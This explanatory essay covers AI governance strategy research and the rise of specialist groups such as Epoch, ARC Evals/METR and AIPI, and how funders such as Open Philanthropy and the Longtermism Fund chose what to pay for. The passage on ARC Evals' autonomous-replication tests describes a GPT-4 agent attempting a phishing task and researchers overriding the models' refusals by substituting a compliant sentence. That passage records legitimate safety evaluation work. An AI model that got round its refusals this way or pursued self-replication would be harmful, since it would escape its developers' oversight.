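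The survey came just before ChatGPT's release, and Rethink Priorities published its announcement on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out. Aird acknowledged that the report might already seem to have odd omissions, because these events had created new chances to influence policy.

### When to stop looking for clarity

Aird led a research team and wanted research to continue, but he also set out the case for doing less of it. Treaties and government agencies take years to establish, so people who wait five years to understand the situation better may start too late. And if everyone who worries about doing harm holds back, AI policy will be left to people who are less concerned about it.

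A hypothetical example shows how urgency can outweigh the value of research. Suppose a licensing rule has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. Pursuing the rule now lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. If a year of research were certain to reveal which way the rule works, the average benefit would rise to 0.6 points, because people would pursue the rule only if it helped. But suppose the research has a 10% chance of settling the question, and people go ahead with the rule if it doesn't. Then the average benefit is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.24 points. If waiting a year would reduce the rule's effect by more than a sixth, acting now is better.

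Muehlhauser's experience suggests that the 10% is not absurdly low, and after ChatGPT many people thought they had more to lose by waiting. This would explain a turn away from strategy research even if its questions were as important as ever, and it fits the reasons Rethink Priorities' team gave for changing its work in 2023. The example leaves out Aird's point that action can also produce clarity. Someone who shows officials an early version of a policy may learn within weeks that they would never consider it, so nobody needs to spend a year working out its effects.

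### A map of fifteen perspectives

In 2022, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to sort out the disagreement by mapping it. His introduction to the project, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, lists 15 perspectives, each with its own assumptions about the technology, idea of success and recommendations. People with a "containing" perspective want the world to delay advanced AI or never build it. Those with a "partisan" perspective would help a chosen developer build it first, while those with a "coalitional" one prefer a joint project that everyone can support. The "exploratory" view is that the field still knows too little to act safely and should do more research.

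Maas's list of 15 perspectives makes the field sound more divided than it was. The last entry is a placeholder for anything Maas had not thought of, and two others are reasons to wait and see or to work on a different risk, which leaves 12 approaches to AI. A commenter who identified with ten of the perspectives argued that they were mostly different ways to make the future go better, and that the field should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arose.

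Maas agreed that people could combine perspectives, and he thought a mixture was probably better than a consensus view because everyone was so uncertain. But some combinations don't work. Certain perspectives recommend telling policymakers plainly about artificial general intelligence, while some versions of others recommend avoiding the subject. Backing one developer in a race also makes it harder to organize a joint project with its rivals. Disagreements matter only when one group's plan would damage another's, which is less common than a list of 15 perspectives suggests.

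Maas's own tentative position depended a good deal on two unknowns, the time left before advanced AI and the difficulty of alignment. By default he favoured a mixture of research, community-building, flexible regulation and work on the safety of existing systems. If advanced AI seemed very close and alignment reasonably likely to succeed, he would switch to rules written specifically for advanced AI and to preparing for a single decisive attempt at alignment. If alignment seemed extremely unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containment. Trend data can help estimate the time left, and tests of AI systems might eventually help show how difficult alignment is, but he would still have to reason from those facts to a choice of strategy.

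The series stopped after its second post, though Maas said he planned to turn it into a longer report. IAPS, which grew out of Rethink Priorities' team, later returned to the same task with *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues. *Strategic Visions* compares nine views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI and asks which policy goals would be useful under each. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, but increasing the American lead over China is less valuable under views that aim to preserve an international balance of power. A donor can therefore fund better cybersecurity without deciding which of the nine views is right.

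### Research as preparation

By another standard, research that leaves a question open can still provide most of what its funders paid for. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from the idea that research matters through the decisions that other people eventually make, such as chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. In his account, research helps by producing assets for those decisions, which might be technical solutions or strategic insights, but also trusted advisers who understand the problem.

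Dafoe, who had founded GovAI, distinguished two ways of valuing this work. Under the product model, research is worth funding because it answers a specific question, as vaccine research does. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers becoming more competent, gaining authority, meeting experts from other fields, and training junior colleagues who later take important jobs. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than its answers. He still advised most researchers to focus on producing good answers, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending partly by the people it trains.

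Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He expected almost any plan written many years in advance to fail, because success would depend on details that nobody could foresee. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the outcome of the 1945–46 attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe thought that attempt would have benefited from a supply of experts with broad knowledge whom the people in power trusted.

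Muehlhauser's 2021 post cites Dafoe's model, and much of its advice follows the same thinking. He encouraged longtermists to build skills and credibility to prepare for an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions about AI. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came before 2100. Rethink Priorities' survey also looks better by this standard. Aird said two training programmes for people entering the field had put the report on their reading lists, so it was useful for teaching whether or not it settled any of the 53 goals.

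But a group can cite field-building to excuse almost any result. Dafoe led a group that would benefit if donors accepted his argument, and he offered no calculation behind the 80%. A donor could check whether a group's former researchers went on to influential jobs, but would struggle to know how they would have done without it. The argument also applies to specialist organizations, since they train people too. And the trained advisers will eventually have to recommend something. Dafoe recognized this, and thought the product model became more appropriate as a problem grew clearer and more urgent and demanded a written solution.

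### Twelve goals in 2023

By spring 2023 people were asking for written solutions. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) appeared on 17 April, about five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, Muehlhauser recalled his earlier doubts, wrote that much had changed, and listed 12 goals that he now thought would probably help. They included licences for developing the most powerful models, tracking of advanced chips, safety tests with some role for an independent auditor, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He did not claim to have invented any of them. None was ready to put into law, and he warned that any of them could turn out to be harmful.

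At least some of the questions seem to have had answers, because a funder who could find very few worthwhile goals in 2021 had found a dozen within two years. He did not explain how much of the change came from research and how much from events, but research clearly changed his mind on at least one issue. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but recent analyses had made him weakly oppose them, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He thought that more analysis could change his mind again. He had also reached a partial view on the pace of progress, which was that being able to slow AI down later, during the most dangerous period, seemed more important than slowing it in 2023.

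The economist Tyler Cowen was willing to accept some of Muehlhauser's proposals but strongly opposed others. He thought that requiring security features on chips could amount to complete surveillance of computer use, and he complained that nobody had ever modelled the fears behind the list. Muehlhauser gave little of his reasoning and wrote that the post should not convince anyone. A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share more of the reasoning. Anyone who had doubted the private strategy work of earlier years had the same problem with this list, because it gave conclusions with few of the arguments for them.

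Agreement came more easily on narrower questions. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), GovAI sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 safety practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. An average of 85.2% agreed with each practice, and only one of the 50 lacked majority support.

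The respondents did not have to rank the practices or pay for them, which made it easy to agree. Still, the contrast with the strategists' arguments makes sense, because people who disagree about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down can all want to know what a new model can do. But companies could not follow the advice on outside audits unless someone outside them was able to do the audits.

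## How the specialists came to exist

The specialists may have emerged because by 2022 they had something to measure, and because a small group could start work without first founding its own charity. These conditions explain Epoch well and ARC Evals fairly well, but they do little to explain the AI Policy Institute (AIPI).

### Epoch and the measurement of compute

In February 2022, two months before Epoch AI started work, several of its founders published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, an analysis of the dataset that became Epoch's. By the time Epoch announced itself in June, Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD had all featured the work, so people outside the field were interested in these figures months before ChatGPT came out.

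Each entry in the dataset lists one model's name, developers and publication date. Where the developers published enough information, it also lists the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), the amount of training data and the training compute.

Developers often leave out the compute, so someone has to estimate it. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a good approximation is:

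training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

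A researcher who doesn't know the number of tokens can sometimes estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company says it trained a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the researcher might assume they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure for GPT-3. If the chips actually ran at 30%, the estimate is a third too high. An error of that size is barely visible on a chart where the largest models used millions of times more compute than the smallest, but it could matter a great deal to a company close to a legal limit.

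OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a reason to keep these records. It describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI fitted the curve *L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c* to the smaller models, where *L* is the loss and *C* the training compute, and extrapolated to GPT-4. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not confidently apply either method of estimation. Epoch's founders would have had much less data to plot if companies had become this secretive a few years earlier.

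Rethink Priorities helped turn the dataset into an organization by acting as Epoch's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor typically receives a project's donations, employs its staff and keeps its accounts, so the project can hire people before it becomes a legal entity. Epoch planned to hire for two to four full-time roles in its first summer, at salaries from $60,000 to $80,000. By early 2023, it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine working full-time, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. It had also completed most of a year's work and received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Epoch called Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, which handled the administration, a core part of its success. FHI, by contrast, had struggled to get even small grants processed.

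However, generalists could use the same arrangement, as GovAI had when it left Oxford. Cheap administration helps explain why new organizations could form in these years, but it gave specialists no advantage over generalists.

### A testing project inside a theory group

A model's training compute is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing, and exam results are not much better. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. But Beth Barnes, who founded ARC Evals, said in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that professional exams predict people's job performance much better than they predict what models can do. Someone therefore had to test the models on realistic work.

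Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started the project. ARC housed it, although it was an odd fit for an organization that mainly did theoretical alignment research. ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, advised the project. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a leading generalist, also advised it while it was still small.

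Barnes's team designed its tests by starting with a story of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, working out what the system would have to do in that story, and turning those activities into tasks the staff could run repeatedly. For instance, an AI system that needed computing power might have to find criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tried to stop them. The staff could not let a model deal with real criminals, so they needed a safer task that required similar skills. Each step from the story to the task loses some realism, and Barnes told Filan that much of the work was understanding what had been lost.

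Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave ARC access to several versions of it as part of a programme in which outside experts looked for ways the model could do harm. ARC's staff tested these versions for autonomous replication, using a program that let the model delegate work to copies of itself. In preliminary experiments, the versions were ineffective at replicating autonomously.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on examples of the task. It also never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged had improved in ways relevant to some of the earlier models' limitations. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either. METR's *Research* page dates ARC's own account of the tests, which also covered Anthropic's Claude, to 17 March 2023,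 three days after the release.

### Twelve tasks for GPT-4 and Claude

In the project's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system with this ability could replicate, improve itself and change its approach when a plan failed. They did not require it to be able to break out of its developer's systems, because a thief might copy the model and release it.

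The team built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave them the same 12 tasks. It chose tasks that should be easier than surviving and replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from being able to replicate. Even an agent that passed them all might not be able to.

The agents completed nine of their 48 attempts. All four found a password in a file system, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, two made a phone call through an online service, and one listed the BBC's ten most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included counting the dogs in a picture and setting up an open-source language model on a rented server.

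The most ambitious attempt was a phishing attack in which a GPT-4 agent had to trick a consenting student into giving away a Harvard password. The agent took more than 100 actions and made serious mistakes at almost every stage. It researched someone else with the same name, built an unconvincing login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site. Both GPT-4 and Claude refused some of the work as unethical. A researcher then replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model usually carried on. The team wanted to measure whether the agents could do the tasks, so the results don't show whether an unmodified model would be willing to do them.

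From these failures, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. They also thought it highly unlikely that casual users of the same models, without access to fine-tuning, could get close. These conclusions seem justified because the agents often failed at basic steps. But the report could not put an upper limit on what GPT-4 or Claude might do with better software around them or with further training. The team also said that its tests offered little assurance about a next-generation model trained with 100 times more effective compute, unless somebody also ran tests during training.

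The report's comparison of two versions of GPT-4 showed why further training worried the team. The released version completed three more tasks than an early version in a similar setup, although OpenAI had trained it between the two versions to be more helpful and less harmful, apparently without intending to make it better at replicating. The early version could also take in less text at a time, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

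ARC Evals' results also lacked a human comparison. A reader of its summary asked how an average programmer would do with the same prompts and tools, and expected that person to finish most or all of the tasks eventually. But a single attempt by a person can be misleading. Barnes told Filan that an Anthropic engineer scored nothing on one of METR's later research tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

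Later experience gave some support to the early findings on GPT-4. Before the model's release, Barnes's team forecast how often the public would get it to do things the team had thought impossible. By 2024, this had happened less often than forecast. Barnes still did not rule out that some untried technique could make GPT-4 far more capable. At the time of its early tests, ARC Evals said it had not yet completed an evaluation it would call authoritative.

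When ARC Evals left ARC and became METR, the notice in METR's *Updates* described the separation as the end of an "incubation period", which suggests that the move was a planned stage of growth. By then the project had its own leader and its own kind of work, so it had little reason to stay in a theory group. ARC had done more than a fiscal sponsor would, lending the project a respected name and a senior researcher's advice while the team still had to persuade companies to share unreleased models.

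### A think tank that bought its data

Daniel Colson, AIPI's co-founder and executive director, had previously co-founded a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation and another providing personal assistants. He had also researched sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk. Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023) covered AIPI's first poll on 10 August 2023, and AIPI promised more results for the next day.

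In its launch announcement, AIPI said that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and to recommend legislation. It planned to use frequent polls to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI policy. It expected politicians to find a slowdown attractive because most voters wanted one, though it conceded that voters still cared more about other issues.

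AIPI did not need to build its own polling method. YouGov, a commercial polling company, questioned voters for it online, and AIPI had its first results in the press less than three weeks after the survey closed. AIPI used the same method for its September poll of 1,118 voters. It reported margins of error of 3.3 percentage points for the first poll and 3.2 for the second. A simple random sample of 1,001 people, the size of the first poll, would have a margin of about 3.1 points at the usual 95% confidence level, because the margin for an evenly split question is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. Pollsters often report a slightly wider margin to allow for weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors from leading questions or from differences between people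 who answer online surveys and other voters.

The polling method and the polling company both existed before 2023, and GovAI had surveyed the public about AI years earlier. Someone could have founded AIPI in 2018 if the ability to run polls had been enough. By 2023 demand had changed, because voters had heard of ChatGPT and Congress was discussing AI bills.

### Division of labour

Epoch's founders designed the organization partly for strategists. They announced it as a group that "works to support AI strategy", and said that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed to know when and how transformative AI might arrive. They planned to work closely with Open Philanthropy and with Rethink Priorities' AI governance team. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy was one of Epoch's two advisers. Epoch's first publications included guides to two elaborate forecasting models by Davidson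 and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy.

A simplified example shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Suppose a strategist believes that training transformative AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that the largest training run so far used 10²⁴. The compute used in the largest runs would have to grow a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings. That would take ten years if it doubles every six months, and twenty if it doubles every year. Epoch can estimate the doubling time from its dataset, but the figure of 10³⁰ has to come from a theory of what it takes to build such a system, not from data on past models. Cotra's model is a serious attempt to estimate that figure, partly by comparison with the human brain. Epoch expected its work on trends to supply numbers for such models, and the models to help it choose which trends to study.

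At Epoch, Lennart Heim worked out what the organization's findings meant for AI governance. Anderljung also listed him as the compute specialist on GovAI's policy team. One of that team's first questions was whether governments can use computing power to oversee AI, and the answer depends in part on facts that Epoch collects. If only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, for example, a government could realistically inspect all of them.

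ARC Evals had similar ties. Cotra helped draft its first public report, and Davidson commented on it. Although Barnes's team supplied a specialist service, it also had to do some strategy research. It worked backwards from stories of catastrophe and had to decide which dangers mattered most before it could decide what to test. By 2024, as METR, it was also recommending how companies and governments should act on the results.

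These ties suggest that the specialists probably did not begin as rivals to the generalists. Open Philanthropy's strategists would have had little reason to advise Epoch and help write ARC Evals' report if they thought either group would replace them. But a group that is useful to strategists can still compete with them for grants or staff later. METR now lists at least one prominent generalist, Cotra, among its technical staff, but she had already moved to grantmaking, so METR did not take her from Open Philanthropy's strategy team.

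Supply also doesn't explain why anyone did this work. University researchers could read the same papers as Epoch's founders, and once GPT-4 was public they could build agents from it too. They also had far more people. Barnes was somewhat surprised that academics didn't do more careful testing. She thought this was partly because building a good test is tedious, since someone has to organize many people and check for all the ways the data might be wrong. Academics could get a reasonable share of the credit for publishing something less careful. She also told Filan that groups like hers could more easily raise money to pay many people to do the work.

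## Funders and work they could judge

Barnes's team could hire people for tedious testing because donors were willing to pay for it. One common explanation for the rise of single-service organizations is that donors could judge a dataset or a test result more easily than a theory of the AI transition. When money is scarce, ordinary caution about uncertain projects can lead donors to favour work that is easy to judge, even if they place no value on that quality itself.

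### How uncertainty affects a grant decision

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true values of the projects a funder considers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the projects are worth more than 1. The funder sees only an impression of each project, which is its true value plus random error, or noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for an easy-to-judge project, such as a dataset, and 2 for a hard-to-judge one, such as a long report on how AI might transform the economy.

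A careful funder knows that most projects are close to average, so it doesn't take a glowing impression at face value. It shrinks the impression towards 0, and shrinks it more if the impression is unreliable:

estimated value = impression ÷ (1 + noise²)

The funder therefore divides its impression of an easy-to-judge project by 1.25 and its impression of a hard-to-judge project by 5. If it funds everything with an estimated value above 1, a dataset has to look better than 1.25 and a strategy report better than 5. About 13% of the easy-to-judge projects and about 1.3% of the hard-to-judge ones get funded, even though the true values of both kinds have the same distribution.

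| Estimated value needed for a grant | Easy-to-judge projects that pass | Hard-to-judge projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Above 0.5 | 29% | 13% |
| Above 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Above −1 | 87% | 99% |

When money is scarce, a funder is more likely to support projects that are easy to judge. The order reverses when the funder has so much money that it sets the bar at −1, because it then rejects only projects it is fairly confident are bad, and it can seldom be that confident about a project that is hard to judge.

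Among hard-to-judge projects, the best ones lose the most. A project with a true value of 2 is better than about 98% of the others. If the funder's bar is 1, that project has a 93% chance of a grant if it is easy to judge, but only 7% if it is hard to judge. The funder's caution is still reasonable. If it took its impressions at face value, it would approve a third of the hard-to-judge projects, and those would be worth only about 0.5 on average, half of what it was aiming for.

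The reversal happens only if the bar is below the value of an average project, which is unusual in philanthropy. But even lowering the bar from 1 to 0.5 cuts the advantage of easy-to-judge projects from about 10:1 to about 2:1. The amount of noise also depends on the evaluator. A grantmaker who has argued with a strategist for years may judge a report quite accurately, while a newcomer has little to go on. Legibility should therefore matter most to donors who know little about the field, and more to everyone when money is tight.

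### What rewards do to the work itself

The example treats the projects as fixed, but researchers choose what to work on partly based on what donors will fund. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar problem between employers and employees. They wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their staff would respond strongly to incentives.

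Their answer is that most jobs include several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores will probably get higher scores, but the teachers may take the extra time from encouraging curiosity, which the test doesn't measure. In a simple version of the model, where the employer can measure only one of two tasks and the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for the measurable task is

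bonus = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the other task, and *k* is the effort the employee takes away from the other task for each extra unit spent on the measurable one. Suppose an hour spent on a dataset is worth 3 and an hour spent on strategy is worth 2. If each extra hour on the dataset takes half an hour from strategy, the best bonus is 2. If it takes a full hour, the best bonus falls to 1. If an hour of strategy is also worth 3, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage. (An employee who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus still, because measured output depends partly on luck.)

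Research groups are rarely paid for each result, but a group that has to show results before each grant renewal is under similar pressure. It may spend a year on something it can show a donor and postpone a harder question that matters more. General support grants, which let a group decide how to use the money, are closer to a fixed wage. Open Philanthropy gave general support to Epoch, GovAI and AI Impacts, which reduced the pressure but didn't remove it, since all three would need more money later.

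Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks between jobs. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to a colleague on a steady wage. By that reasoning, a separate data organization could help strategy research, because strategists would no longer feel obliged to produce data themselves. This works only if someone keeps paying the strategists. Documented cases of donors drawing a generalist group's effort toward measurable work are hard to find. GovAI and Rethink Priorities both said they turned to policy because of the chance to influence governments.

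### A fund that required legibility

The Longtermism Fund made legibility a criterion for its grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, launched the fund in August 2022. Longview chose the grants and Giving What We Can wrote the public reports. They expected people new to longtermism to prefer larger organizations whose work took less background knowledge to understand. The older Long-Term Future Fund mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and new organizations, and did not require the case for each grant to be understandable to the public. The new fund's founders thought highly of the older fund. They wanted legible grants to suit a wider range of donors, and did not claim that legible work was better.

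The fund's first round, which Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced that December, distributed $175,000 from 295 donors. Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team, a generalist group separate from the AI governance team, received $30,000, or 17%. It worked on strategy for improving the long-term future, including whether to invest in new causes. Longview justified the grant by citing Rethink Priorities' record of research that had helped people make decisions. The largest grant, $70,000, went to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, an academic institute for technical alignment research.

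In the second round, ARC Evals received $220,000 of the $562,000 awarded, the largest of five grants, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023). Longview cited a strong plan and promising early progress. As an example of success, the report gave the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a donor can appreciate without knowing how to design a test of autonomous replication. The grant covered only a small part of the millions of dollars ARC Evals needed for the following 18 months.

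These two rounds fit the idea that specialists benefit when funders want work they can judge, but they are weak evidence for it. The fund deliberately spread its first round across several causes, and it took no applications, so there is no list of strategy groups it turned down. It also supported some fairly abstract work. The second round included $52,000 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to hold workshops on how a crisis could escalate to nuclear war, how likely each path was and what might prevent it. Longview noted that policymakers take Carnegie's analysis seriously. An institution's reputation can apparently make strategic research acceptable to donors who can't judge it themselves.

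When the fund launched, a reader asked whether the best projects might be too illegible for it to support. Others involved in grantmaking replied that a skilled grantmaker would still recognize such a project and could refer it to another funder. They added that excellent but illegible projects already had good sources of money in the Long-Term Future Fund and an FTX Foundation programme, which was gone within three months.

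Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can also replied. He thought the new fund would increase total funding for longtermist work, but that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than the new fund's typical grant. In November 2023, Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (the fund's new name) that he no longer held this view of the smaller grants, because he now understood both funds better. He still thought the constraint of legibility could make the fund less cost-effective.

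Townsend's change of mind does little to settle the question. The evaluation found no good reason to prefer either fund and recommended both. Giving What We Can's researchers had spent only about ten working days on each organization they evaluated, and they had helped to create one of the two funds, as Townsend acknowledged. He also noted that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. If that uncertainty is warranted, even a grantmaker with plenty of background knowledge has to judge grants on very noisy evidence.

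Townsend also criticized his own organization's reports on the fund. Longview had usually considered the case against a grant, but Giving What We Can had left those arguments out of the reports. Donors could easily understand what they were paying for but had less help deciding whether it was a good idea.

The fund may also have changed the mix of work less than its grants suggest. By its own account, it often supported projects that another donor would have funded anyway. If its $220,000 allowed another donor to give less to ARC Evals, that donor could have spent the difference on work that was harder to judge.

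### FTX and the supply of money

In early 2022, donors seemed to have plenty of money. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund launched in February and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022). About $20 million of this was for AI.

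The Future Fund's favourite method was regranting. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, asked them to find good projects, and approved their choices unless it saw a problem such as a conflict of interest. Approval usually took less than 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that he could work on biosecurity policy full-time. The fund approved it within a day, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

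Regranting could help an opaque project because the person deciding might already know it well. In the invented example, that person would judge the project with less noise, without lowering the bar. Beckstead and colleagues set aside more than $100 million for the programme, and regrantors had spent about $31 million by mid-June. But the fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of those grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. By that estimate, trust in regrantors made a difference to only about $6 million of grants.

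Even in the most generous months of the period, funding was selective enough that work that was hard to judge had no advantage. The Future Fund received more than 1,700 applications in an open call and funded 69 of them, or about 4%. Its staff thought it healthy for effective altruists to ask what concrete things they could make happen, rather than more abstract questions about what the movement should do. Some of the money still went to groups that studied AI strategy, including up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI researchers.

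The Future Fund shut down in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy expected to hear from many of the organizations that had relied on it. Open Philanthropy also had less to give, partly because shares in Meta had fallen, and its main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its bar for grants. During the pause, it kept its existing promises and made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed highly likely to meet the higher bar, especially small ones.

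Open Philanthropy set the new bar by ranking nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. For any two grants, it asked which it would make if it could make only one. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would still clear the new bar, according to Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, from January 2023. Another 30% had gone to borderline grants, which it would now make only if they met certain conditions, such as not taking too long to investigate.

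That condition is the most direct evidence that legibility affected a major funder's choices. If two borderline projects seemed equally promising, Open Philanthropy could now refuse the one that took longer to check and fund the other. The invented example suggests how large the effect of a higher bar might be. If the bar rises from 0.5 until the number of successful easy-to-judge projects falls by 45%, the number of successful hard-to-judge projects falls by 83%. The 45% figure is the share of past grant money that Open Philanthropy's central estimate put below its new bar.

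Specialists in each area ranked Open Philanthropy's grants. They combined rough estimates of impact with their own intuitions, because Open Philanthropy had tried more formal calculations of value per dollar and did not trust the results enough to act on them. A funder that relies this much on its staff's judgement can support work that outsiders would struggle to understand. Open Philanthropy also expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so it could raise its bar for grants without cutting the total. Competition increased because more good projects needed money.

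### What the largest funder paid for

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1.96 million to Epoch in June 2022, two months after Epoch started work. In early 2023, Epoch sought $6.07 million to cover two years. Open Philanthropy gave it $6.92 million that April, a few months after raising its standard for grants.

The same funder also paid for broader work throughout this period. The table covers its published grants to Epoch and to three groups with a wider remit.

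| Recipient | Grants from June 2022 to the end of 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | $2.0 million, $0.2 million and $6.9 million | $9.1 million |
| GovAI | $3.0 million, $2.5 million, $0.6 million and $0.4 million | $6.5 million |
| IAPS | $2.9 million and $0.8 million | $3.7 million |
| AI Impacts | $0.4 million and $0.6 million | $1.0 million |

Epoch received more than any one of the broader groups, but together those groups received $11.2 million, about $2 million more than Epoch. Open Philanthropy had also given GovAI about $3 million before this period, mostly to build up the field. It gave IAPS $2.92 million in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April, so the higher bar had not ended its support for a group that began inside a generalist team. In 2024 it also gave Rethink Priorities a further $2.1 million, shared among several programmes including IAPS.

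The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had done better still, with an award of about £13 million in 2018 for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes the award, part of which was conditional on successful hiring. In 2021, during the faculty's hiring freeze, Open Philanthropy still gave FHI $3.1 million for its research scholars. The difficulty of judging FHI's work does not seem to have made Open Philanthropy less willing to fund it.

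Open Philanthropy also kept funding AI Impacts, a much smaller group. *AI Impacts — General Support* records $364,893 in June 2022, the same month as Epoch's first grant, and a further $620,000 over two years in 2023. Epoch's grant was about five times as large in 2022 and eleven times as large in 2023. The difference could reflect a preference for easily checked work, or a belief that Epoch had a bigger team and more ambitious plans. Comparing the two groups is a poor test of whether legibility affected funding, because AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is about as easy to understand as a chart of training compute.

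These grants are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for open-ended strategy than their totals suggest, because by 2023 GovAI and the team that became IAPS had turned towards policy research, and GovAI also trained people. Two smaller payments are better evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted help with broad strategic questions. It gave Rethink Priorities a $612,185 contract for AI governance research that it thought might inform its own grantmaking strategy. It also gave Epoch $188,558 for what it called "worldview investigations" related to AI.

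Both payments make sense for a funder that, as Muehlhauser had written, did not know which intermediate goals to support. Such research can justify its cost by making later applications easier to judge. But the sum for Epoch's broader work was only 2% of what it received from Open Philanthropy in these years.

The grants to ARC also fit poorly with a simple preference for measurable work. In November 2022, the month of the pause, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes research on how to align AI with human interests and doesn't mention model tests. ARC could have spent some of the general support on ARC Evals, but the stated reason for the grant was technical research that few donors could have assessed themselves.

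### Donors from outside the field

Being able to judge the work easily probably mattered much more to donors who had never specialized in AI risk. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding collaboration based at the conference organization TED, arranged about $38 million for Canary, a project in which METR and the research organization RAND would test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is almost twice what Epoch had received from Open Philanthropy by then, and METR calls it its first "institutional-scale funding".

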